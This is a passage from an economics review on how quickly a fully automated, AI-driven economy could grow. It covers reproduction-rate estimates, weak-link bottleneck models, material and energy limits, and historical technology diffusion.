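| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice as much capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

If people consume nothing, the economy doubles in 1.5 years at today's level of plant use, 1.2 years at the emergency level, and nine months if plants run nonstop. If people consume part of output, these times rise to 3 years, about 2.2 years and about 1.2 years. Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the emergency level and nonstop, because robots could do maintenance faster than people but machines would still need to cool down and tools would still wear out. With 2017 production methods, then, the economy could double every year only if people reinvested nearly everything.

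For the last row, Binder uses a standard economic rule for dividing output between consumption and investment:

growth rate = (maximum rate − discount rate) / η

The discount rate measures how much less people value the future than the present. Eta (η) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The last row corresponds to a discount rate of 10% and an η of 1.5. At emergency use, the economy reinvests a little over half of what is left after replacing worn-out capital. With the same discount rate, the doubling time would be 1.4 years for an η of 1 and 2.8 years for an η of 2. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2, so how much people choose to consume matters about as much as any of the engineering assumptions.

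Competition could push investment higher. If two equally large countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. Governments that feared falling behind might therefore reinvest more than their citizens would like.

Other countries' data give similar results, so the result doesn't depend on some peculiarity of American industry. Binder applied the method to 18 rich countries, assuming free labour and today's plant use. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are distorted, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54.

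The nonstop figures are less reliable, because Binder assumes that machines wear out at the same yearly rate however much they run. If wear rose in proportion to use, the free-labour rate would be about 9 percentage points lower with machines running nonstop, but only 2.5 points lower at emergency use.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) also estimated that, with existing technology, robots and their factories could copy themselves in about a year. Hanson's model, described earlier, gave a similar doubling time of 18 months.

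### Redesigning production for robots

Factories today are designed around human workers and their wages. In a later part of the series, Binder asks how much faster an automated economy could grow if it redesigned production using only current or past methods. The central estimate is a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

The safest saving is to remove what only people need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. If construction were also as fast as builders have ever managed, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.88 a year, doubling about every nine and a half months.

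The other savings are less certain:

- **Better management.** The most productive tenth of plants in a typical industry make at least 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI managers could close about a third of that gap.
- **Less durable equipment.** In an economy that doubles every year, a machine does most of its useful work in its first few years. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner may then be a better investment than ones that last for decades.
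- **More labour and less machinery.** Robot labour would cost about 8% of today's wages, so it could pay to use more workers and fewer specialised machines.

Together, these changes raise the rate to about 1.3 a year. Binder checks the last idea against US tables going back to 1947. Over the past seventy years, American industry has saved labour by using more machinery, and the maximum reproduction rate has more than halved as a result. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could be better suited to an economy with cheap robots than a modern mill with five workers. Combining the best methods from each period with the other savings gives a rate of up to 1.8 a year.

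The faster figures rely on extrapolating from small changes to very large ones. For example, economists estimate how easily labour can replace machinery from modest differences in wages, but Binder applies these estimates to a fall of more than 90% in the cost of labour. The fastest construction times also allow no time for planning permission or other regulation.

The doubling time of four to eight months also excludes consumption. Applying the same rule as before lengthens it to roughly 7 to 14 months. In this calculation, the economy could therefore double every year with substantial consumption, but this requires better methods as well as robots.

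### Getting there from today's economy

Even once machines could do all the work, the economy could not immediately start doubling every year. Today's economy makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods and services, so it would first have to build up heavy industry. Binder models this change with 71 industries, while keeping people's consumption at or above today's level.

Machinery and metal production could double within months because both are small today. Of the essential industries, electricity takes the longest to double because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder therefore uses electricity and other utilities as a rough measure of the whole economy's size.

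| Assumptions | Years until output of utilities doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Today's plant use, no delays | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Emergency use, no delays | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Emergency use, half-year delays, half of output invested | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Emergency use, one-year delays, 30% of output invested | 6.7 | more than 10 |

According to Binder, electricity would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The prices of machinery and other physical goods would rise at first, as investors competed for scarce equipment and construction workers. More people might even work in factories during the boom.

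Dismantling existing buildings and machines for parts would save at most a few months. Most of them still produce things people want, and many of the rest are houses, which are of little use for building factories.

The growth could also start from a small base. In a simpler model, investors build a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it produces. The economy doubles in about five years if they put in 13% of GDP each year, about what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%. Investing less than a hundredth as much delays the doubling by only about seven years because the automated sector soon provides most of its own growth. One group of investors could therefore start the process if they had the machines and no one stopped them.

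### Payback times and biological growth

The independent researcher Carl Shulman argues in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* that the economy could eventually double in well under a year, perhaps within months.

Part of the argument is that AI chips and robots could quickly pay for themselves. Shulman estimates that a $30,000 AI chip has roughly the computing power of a human brain. If it could do the work of a professional who earns $100 an hour, it would pay for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. An industrial robot costing $50,000 to $100,000 could replace several factory workers and pay for itself within a year. Shulman also expects solar panels to take even less time than they do now to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

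Chips would cost more if companies expanded production very quickly. Shulman notes that the chipmaker TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned factories and equipment worth about $100 billion. If customers had to pay for all of those factories and equipment in a single year, chip prices would more than double. Even then, a chip earning $100 an hour would pay for itself within weeks.

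But machines can be profitable without making the economy grow as fast. They pay for themselves quickly because they replace expensive human labour, but growth also depends on other inputs, and a new chip is of little use to a factory that lacks steel and electricity. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks and a server in about a week, yet the economy that makes them takes around a year to double.

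Shulman also compares the economy with living things, which copy all their own parts. Some cyanobacteria (microbes that live on sunlight) double in 12 hours, duckweed doubles in a couple of days, and fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold within weeks. These examples show that the laws of physics allow complex machinery to copy itself quickly.

The biological examples are weaker evidence about an industrial economy. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that larger and more complicated organisms generally reproduce more slowly. Shulman replied that this is partly because wild animals have to search for food. With unlimited food, farm chickens bred for fast growth become larger than wild adults in six weeks. People also take years to learn, while a trained AI system can be copied at once. This explains part of the pattern, but an industrial economy also has to build the mines and power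 plants that supply it. Binder's calculation includes those, so it is the better guide to what existing industry could do. The biological examples matter more for technology that nobody has built yet.

### Whether robots could do the work

Binder's growth rates all depend on full automation, and his calculation gives no probability that it will happen. When reposting Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen, but calls this a claim about technology rather than economics. Shulman thinks it more likely than not that a transformation of this kind will clearly begin within 20 years, but this is a personal judgement about AI that can't be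 derived from payback times or input-output tables.

For the economy to double every year, robots and AI would have to do essentially everything in manufacturing, construction, mining and energy supply, including repairs. People could still work as doctors, lawyers and babysitters without slowing the growth of factories.

In 2026, robots could do only a small part of the work that a fully automated economy would require. In August, Binder reported that they could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. General-purpose language models could control robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. These are advances in handling varied objects, but robots are still far from being able to build a power station. Binder also says that current AI is not close to doing all the cognitive work that people do.

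Binder argues that control has held robots back more than hardware has. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but engineers had to program every movement because the arms could neither see nor think. Machines under human remote control have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also built structures under water and performed surgery. People with simple two-fingered hook prostheses can farm and weld. These examples are good evidence that AI with human-level skill could do a wide range of physical work with existing hardware. They don't show that the machines could work as fast as people, or for 8,760 hours a year without frequent repairs.

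The assumed price is more plausible. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Humanoid robots use parts similar to those in cars, so $30,000 seems reasonable for a mass-produced one. But Unitree's robot is small and can't yet do most jobs, so its price is weak evidence of what a more capable robot would cost.

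Robot production could probably grow fast enough for the economy to double every year. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged, and found that production of established types of robot had doubled every 10 to 16 months. Binder's model reaches 20 million robots after about four years. A small industry can double by buying more motors and steel from other industries, but once robots make up a large part of the economy, those suppliers have to double as well.

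### Chip factories

One reader commenting on Binder's post suggested that advanced chips might be the main obstacle. Chip factories are extremely complex and take a long time to build, so more spending might not expand them fast enough. Even if existing factories were enough at first, they could become a bottleneck after a few doublings.

Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that the economy could make up for slow construction by starting more factories earlier. If the economy doubles every year, a factory that takes three years to build will open in an economy eight times as large as when construction began. Many factories must therefore be under construction at once, which is expensive but affordable if chips are a small share of total cost. Binder also acknowledged not having studied chips in detail, and said the analysis might have missed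 a bottleneck because the tables group chips with other products.

The reader's concern seems justified. Production of something that accounts for a small share of spending can still be hard to expand, and an average over the whole electronics industry can hide a bottleneck in one specialised machine or material. Binder's answer works only if extra money can increase the number of factories under construction.

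AI chip production is doubling roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, but this does not settle whether a fully automated economy could do the same. TSMC said in 2023 that AI chips brought in only 6% of its revenue, so production could double several times by taking over capacity from other chips. After that, the industry would have to build new factories at the same pace to keep doubling production.

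Shulman thinks the chip industry could expand much faster than it does today. Companies such as TSMC limit their expansion partly because they fear that demand will fall, and partly because training skilled staff takes years. Both problems would be less serious if demand were growing rapidly and AI systems could do the engineering, but these changes would not shorten the manufacturing steps themselves.

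### Construction and other unavoidable delays

Capital that is still under construction produces nothing, and this costs more the faster an economy grows. If an economy could grow at a rate *q* with no delays, and all new capital takes τ (tau) years to come into use, its actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *q* × e^(−*g*τ)

With *q* at 0.79 and a delay of one year, growth falls to 0.49. If better machines then doubled *q*, growth would rise only to 0.75, whereas growth would double if there were no delay. At high growth rates, shortening delays therefore becomes more valuable than making machines more productive.

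Binder's main results assume average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders add materials gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to about a year of construction. Most large factories take one to two years today, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. A year is therefore optimistic for a typical project, but companies have already built much faster. If the average delay for buildings were two years, or about four years of construction, the growth rate would be 0.48 instead of 0.66, before accounting for higher mining costs. Slow construction could therefore rule out annual doubling, though growth would still be explosive.

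Some processes take a fixed amount of time however many robots are available. Concrete has to set, furnace linings have to cure, and metal has to cool. Running more batches at once increases output but doesn't make any batch finish sooner. Shulman accepts that an essential process like this could limit growth, just as pregnancy and childhood limit human population growth to about 4% a year, but he knows of no good example in industry. Setting, curing and cooling take at most weeks, so they are a more serious objection to doubling every month than to doubling every year.

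Regulation could cause much longer delays. Shulman gives the example of nuclear power, which safety rules made uncompetitive in most places even though it was much safer than fossil fuels. Shulman and Binder both expect some governments to allow rapid construction anyway, because the profits and military advantages would be so large. This is a reasonable argument that a worldwide ban would be hard to maintain, but it doesn't show how quickly the countries with most of today's industry would act.

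### Metals and fuel

Annual doubling would quickly use up the best mineral deposits. With poorer ore, companies must dig up and process more rock for each tonne of metal, so Binder assumes that halving the ore's metal content doubles the capital needed for mining. In the first few doublings, this makes mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc two to three times as capital-intensive, and mining iron about one and a half times.

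If metals became harder to mine, growth would slow only slightly, because mining is about 1% of output. Even if mining copper and similar metals took twenty times as much capital, the maximum growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. Iron, the main metal in machines and buildings, is especially plentiful. Known resources exceed 800 billion tonnes of ore, compared with yearly production of 2.5 billion tonnes.

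But materials could run out, not just become more expensive. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, nearly all of which is still in use. An economy that doubled every year would be ten times as large in a little over three years, and if it used as much copper per unit of output as today's, it would need another 7.2 billion tonnes. Binder cites estimates that all remaining copper resources, including undiscovered ones, total 5 to 6 billion tonnes. Below a concentration of about 0.1%, copper is also usually locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

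Aluminium can replace copper in many uses. It makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and most overhead power lines already use it. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large. So a copper shortage would mean redesigning products, but probably would not stop the economy from growing.

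Some rarer metals are harder to replace. The strong magnets in compact electric motors need small amounts of dysprosium if they run hot. To get enough of it, mining companies might have to process 50 to 100 times as much of other rare metals from the same ore. Magnets made without rare metals store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Binder's tables are too coarse to include such shortages separately.

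Fuel is a larger problem than metal. People have already extracted about half of the world's recoverable oil, and building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the rest. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

Binder therefore also calculates growth for an all-electric economy, using costs projected for 2030. Before accounting for construction delays, the maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. One reader objected that four hours is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. More batteries would reduce growth further.

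The headline rate of 0.59 allows for fuel and mining costs doubling, but not for this full switch. If delays slowed the solar economy by the same proportion as in the main calculation, its maximum rate would be about 0.38, and it would double every 1.8 years even with no consumption. Binder writes that without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than to one. To double every year for more than a few years, an economy would therefore need cheaper clean energy or the redesigned production methods described above.

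### Who would want the output

Another reader asked why anyone would build so much, since companies now produce things ultimately because people want them, and people need only so many cars.

Demand would be plentiful at first. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which allows three or four doublings before counting any new products. High returns would also encourage investment. Shulman notes that few people save much more to earn 2% a year, but many would to earn 100%, and those who did would soon own most of the capital.

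Falling wages would not necessarily remove this demand, because the owners of machines would receive the income that workers lost. But the economy would produce what the owners wanted, so total output could grow rapidly while people without capital or public support gained little.

Demand is a more serious problem after ten doublings, when the economy would produce about a hundred times what it would take to make everyone as rich as a wealthy American today. Further growth would depend on new products that people valued highly, or on states and companies that wanted more machines to compete with one another. An arms race could absorb almost any amount of steel and electronics. If countries agreed to avoid one, people might choose to shift spending from investment to consumption long before they ran out of materials.

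## Bottlenecks: tasks that machines do not do

Binder's yearly doubling requires machines to do essentially every task in industry. Many economists expect people to keep doing some tasks for a long time, and argue that even a small share of such tasks, which they call weak links, would keep growth modest. The idea comes from Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts. The model is named after the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, which would have been lost even if its other parts had been stronger.

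### How much a few tasks can hold back

Economists describe weak links with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = (average of *X*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

*X* is how much of each task gets done, the average runs over all tasks, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between them. As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb–Douglas function used earlier. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. At σ = 0.5 the equation simplifies to

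*Y* = 1 / (average of 1/*X*)

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, with one worker doing one unit of each. Output is 1 divided by the average of 1/*X* across the tasks, where *X* is the amount of each task done, so it starts at 1. If machines then make 90 of the tasks free and unlimited, 1/*X* falls to zero for those tasks and stays at 1 for the other ten. The average falls to 0.1, and output rises to 10. Better machines cannot raise output further unless they take over another task. Machines that did the 90 tasks only 100 times as fast as people would already raise output to about 9.2, so most of the gain comes early.

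This assumes that the 90 displaced workers do nothing else. If they all move into the remaining ten tasks, each task has ten workers, the average of 1/*X* falls to 0.01, and output is 100. The true figure would lie between 10 and 100, because not everyone can do every job.

The elasticity matters just as much. The table shows the largest possible rise in output when machines make 90% of tasks free.

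| Elasticity | Workers stay in their old tasks | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | no gain | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.6 | 32-fold | 320-fold |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The last row is the case Davidson and colleagues assumed for their 13% threshold. In every other row the gain is finite and happens once, so its effect on growth depends on how long automation takes. A 2.7-fold rise spread over 50 years is growth of 2% a year, and a hundredfold rise over the same period is 9.6% a year.

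### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also change what people spend money on. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving ones, including many services, grow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. A nurse's pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so nursing becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods even if nurses work as they did before.

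Farming is a clear historical example. A combine harvester now does the threshing that dozens of people once did by hand. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that productivity in American agriculture, measured as output relative to all inputs combined, grew by 3.3% a year from 1950 to 2021. That is roughly a tenfold rise, compared with about 2.4-fold for the whole private business sector. But people don't eat ten times as much when food gets cheap. Aghion, Jones and Jones note in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that agriculture's share of GDP is falling towards zero, and that manufacturing's share is falling too in many countries. Farming is now such a small part of the economy that doubling its productivity again would add little to total growth.

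Something similar has happened with computers. Chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers rose only from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Charles Jones gives one reason in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026): computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

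Jones and Tonetti see the falling share as evidence that the elasticity is below 1. It is decent evidence, but the share also depended heavily on the fact that people kept finding new uses for computers. With a fixed set of tasks and an elasticity of 0.3, even a thousandfold improvement in computers would have cut their share to practically nothing.

### Steady growth close to full automation

Aghion and colleagues built a growth model in which cheaper machines and new uses for them push capital's share of income in opposite directions. Capital does the automated tasks and people do the rest, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. Capital's share rises when machines take over another task, but falls when machines become more plentiful, because that lowers the price of what they produce.

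If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the two effects can balance. Capital's share settles at about a third in their example, and people go on earning two-thirds of all income for doing a vanishing fraction of the tasks. Output grows exponentially. In the long run, with no other technical progress, their equations give

growth rate of output per worker = θ / (1 − σ)

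Here θ (theta) is the fraction of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year. At σ = 0.5, halving the number of remaining tasks eventually quadruples output. If θ is 1%, that halving takes about 70 years and output grows 2% a year.

In this model, growth depends on how fast the share of tasks left to humans shrinks, so an economy that is 99% automated can grow as slowly as one that is 50% automated. The model also explains how the United States could automate work throughout the twentieth century without its growth rate rising. For the same reason, automating research may not cause explosive growth.

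Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that automation could outpace the fall in prices or lag behind it, and that economists did not know enough to say which.

### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti try to answer that question using official US data on output, capital and labour in the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, along with data for five industries, including agriculture and computers. They also needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. For this measurement, which they call "heroic", they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks per sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one.

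By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity at 0.3, so the formula above gives growth of 2.4% a year. That is close to the 2.3% they measure for labour-augmenting productivity, the part of technology that has the same effect as adding workers.

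They also find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Most of the gain from automating a task therefore comes after the switch, as the machine doing it keeps improving. If machines had improved just as fast but had done only the tasks they already did in 1950, productivity growth in the business sector would have been at least 87% lower.

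These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half that estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They run one version in which automation continues at the historical pace of the whole business sector and another in which every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has.

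| | Pace of the business sector | Pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Long run | approaches 19% a year | income becomes infinite before 2060 |

At the business sector's pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had never accelerated. At the computer industry's pace, the economy must double within a year at some point between 2040 and 2060. Both columns assume that the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth at either pace eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. But at the business sector's pace, that 3% makes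 no visible difference for the first 75 years, so nobody could tell in advance from growth statistics whether the share was heading for zero or for 3%.

The projections have been rising. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones showed growth reaching 13% in the fast version. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives 2040 as the year growth reaches that rate.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI did all cognitive work at no cost and nothing else changed. They count this work as a third of GDP and estimate a gain of only 18%. According to Conversable Economist, Jones counts it as half of all inputs in a later article and gets 19%, which matches an elasticity of 0.2. Both calculations leave out what the displaced workers could produce in other jobs. If everyone who lost an office job moved into physical work and did it equally well, the equation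 used to get 18% would give 48%. That is still a small gain from unlimited free cognitive work, but the omission is serious because the calculation is about machines replacing workers.

The slow version of the simulation is a weak forecast because it assumes AI will spread through the economy only as fast as combine harvesters and spreadsheets did. The fast version deserves more attention, although Jones and Tonetti regard it as an extreme case, because a technology that can learn most tasks might automate them faster than earlier computers did.

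### Three replies

Bayesian Investor makes that objection. In this view, AI became a general-purpose learner about a decade ago, too recently to show up in data series that end between 2017 and 2023. Robots able to do general work as well as a typical person would arrive around 2030, and growth would reach at least 30% by 2040. The elasticity would stop mattering once people were no longer the weak links, although energy might then limit growth. The logic is sound, but the date depends on AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks carrying over to physical work.

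Epoch AI replied with a model, *GATE* (2025), in which spending on computing power improves AI, better AI automates more tasks, and automation produces growth that pays for more computing power. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report on its simulations in *AI and explosive growth redux* and call Baumol effects "overrated". In the simulations, world growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do roughly 50–70%.

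In a scenario less favorable to growth, companies captured only part of the value of their AI research, investors saw a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never moved to other tasks. Growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

GATE uses an elasticity of about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's, but the speed of automation probably explains more of the difference. In the simple equation, if workers can move to the remaining tasks, making 30% of tasks free raises output about 2.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.6 and 1.7-fold at 0.3. A 2.5-fold rise amounts to growth of 25% a year if it takes four years, but little more than 2% a year if it takes forty. Automation is fast in GATE because investors in the model spend so much. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, half of the world's total wages.

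Potlogea and Ho consider their model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model also leaves out the robots needed to automate manual work. It is good evidence that bottlenecks need not prevent very fast growth if automation is fast, but it can't show that automation will be fast.

Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can do it, so production can grow 20-fold before it needs more people. This calculation needs no simulation, and it assumes zero elasticity and that all the freed workers move to the remaining task. The elasticity assumption is more cautious than that of Jones and Tonetti, whose value of 0.3 would raise the limit to about 70-fold.

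However, a 20-fold increase is only a little over four doublings. At one doubling a year, people would limit growth again in the fifth year, and ten doublings would require machines to do all but about one task in a thousand. Binder expects machines to have automated the last tasks by the time their economy has grown 20-fold. The condition that is harder to meet is that displaced workers can do the remaining tasks. If the remaining task were repairing chipmaking equipment, the number of people with that skill would have to grow 20-fold in about four years.

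### Which facts decide the matter

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the two camps' disagreement largely to how seriously they take weak links. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Three facts about tasks would settle much of this disagreement.

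The elasticity determines how much a shortage of human work limits output. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for capital and labour, and argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower. But these estimates come from an economy in which no large group of tasks had become nearly free, so they may not hold if that changes.

The smaller the share of tasks left to people, the larger the one-time gain in output can be. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers free to move between tasks, output can rise 100-fold if people keep 10% of tasks and 10,000-fold if they keep 1%.

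The growth rate depends on how fast the share of tasks that machines do not do shrinks, so this matters most for whether output could double every year. By the steady-growth formula, yearly doubling is possible only if machines take over about a quarter of the remaining tasks each year at an elasticity of 0.6, or two-fifths at an elasticity of 0.3. The historical rate is under 2% a year, and the rate in the computer industry was about 4%. Factories would also have to expand fast enough to supply the machines.

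AI has taken over human work at roughly the required pace in one place, Anthropic's own research and development. The company's figures, mentioned earlier, imply that AI took over about a quarter of the remaining human work there in five months of 2026. That is computer work at a company that builds AI, not physical work. If the human share reached zero, the formula would no longer apply, and growth would depend on how fast machines could build more machines.

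### Slow GDP growth with soaring physical output

It also matters which parts of the economy still need people. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that might need people for decades include calming a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring has much to do with factories. But their model has a single kind of output, used for consumption, research and new machines, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers slows steel production, unlike in Binder's calculation.

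GDP and physical output could then grow at very different rates. In the earlier example, people always spent half their income on manufactured goods and half on nursing. Suppose instead that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Goods output still doubles every year and the amount of nursing stays the same, but the price of goods relative to nursing now falls by three-quarters each year.

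| Year | Goods produced (start = 1) | Share of spending on goods | Real GDP (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 1.78 |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 1.94 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 2.00 |

In the tenth year, factories double their output, but real GDP grows by 0.1%. Over the decade, people get a thousand times as many goods, but GDP only doubles because spending shifts almost entirely to nursing. If half of spending always goes on goods, GDP rises 32-fold.

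An economist who forecasts slow GDP growth and an engineer who forecasts a thousandfold expansion of industry could therefore both be right. But GDP also includes the machines that businesses buy. If people put a quarter of their income into machines, and the number of machines they bought doubled every year, real GDP would grow by at least 19% a year however little they spent on consumer goods. For GDP growth to stay slow, the automated sector would have to expand almost entirely by reinvesting its own output while remaining a tiny part of total spending. That is possible, but a sector that can double every year would offer investors very high returns, so they would probably invest much more in it.

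## How fast past technologies spread, and forecasts for AI

Growth from automation depends heavily on how quickly businesses hand tasks over to machines. Businesses have usually taken decades to reorganise around a major invention, and economists who expect modest growth from AI base much of their case on that record.

### Electricity and computers

The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories gained little from electricity until around the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David traced much of the delay to factory design. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, so they gained little. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines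 in the order of the work. Switching to this layout often meant scrapping a plant that still worked, so owners had good reason to wait.

Estimates of the usual delay vary. Charles Jones, as quoted by Conversable Economist, counts about 50 years from Edison's lighting experiments in the 1870s to an electrified economy. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) cites an estimate that electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity. It also cites a Goldman Sachs finding that productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses have adopted it.

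Computers followed a similar course. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains appeared in the late 1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessors. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that information technology then added 0.65 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. The boost later faded. ITIF's *Will AI be the next growth engine* (2025) reports that American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by only 1.6% a year since.

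American income per person grew at about 2% a year throughout. Conversable Economist suggests the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at that pace. If so, AI could be as important as electricity and still leave the growth rate unchanged.

### The fastest growth so far

China has probably had the fastest sustained growth of any large country. Its economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades after the reforms of 1978, doubling roughly every seven years. Growth in East Asian economies peaked at around 12%, according to Potlogea and Ho.

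Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* notes that double-digit growth has happened many times, but as "catch-up growth". Countries that were behind could buy machines and copy methods that richer countries had developed, and could move farm workers into factories. The leading economies have no one to copy, and the United States grew by an average of about 4.1% a year during its post-war boom from 1951 to 1973, according to Karger and colleagues, when its population was growing faster than it is now.

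China expanded its factories, power stations and cities by about 10% a year for decades. This is weak evidence of an upper limit for an automated economy, because China still needed people to do the work. But annual doubling would be about seven times as fast as any growth a large country has sustained.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect AI capabilities to keep growing explosively, but think GDP will respond with "long and variable lags". They limit this claim to the next 10 to 15 years and make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They argue that double-digit growth can arrive that soon only if five assumptions all hold.

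For the economy to double every year, automation would have to be fast and cover the whole economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, cites census data showing that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025. But most of those firms used it for few tasks. The paper estimates that by mid-2026 AI could help with about 14% of the economy's tasks, and that people used it about a tenth of the time when it could help. Together, these estimates imply that people were using AI for only about 1.4% of all work.

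People would also have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. The cost disease applies here too, since Moll and Imas expect some spending to go instead to work that is too messy to automate, services that people value because a person provides them, and goods that need scarce physical inputs.

Rapid growth requires buyers for the output and firms willing to invest in producing it. In the Anthropic Institute's most extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but workers' total income is only 0.5% higher. Nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital, who would have to spend or invest it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas finds that the economy would shrink only under unrealistic conditions. Lost wages could still reduce demand enough to push growth towards the low end of current forecasts, although governments could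 counteract this.

The fourth assumption behind double-digit growth is that AI-driven cyber incidents won't destroy economic value. Of the five assumptions, this one seems the least likely to determine whether growth reaches double digits. If attacks destroyed 5% of output every year, growth would be about five percentage points lower in the first year and normal after that. Attacks would have to destroy a rising share of output to hold growth down for longer.

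The last assumption is explosive technological progress from automated research. The historical trend is discouraging. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes research finding that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing steadily. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate for the whole economy that corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 3.1 in Jones's research equation. With these values, each doubling of productivity makes the next percentage gain nearly nine times as hard. The ratio λ/β is 0.32, far below both the threshold of 1 and the central estimates for AI software.

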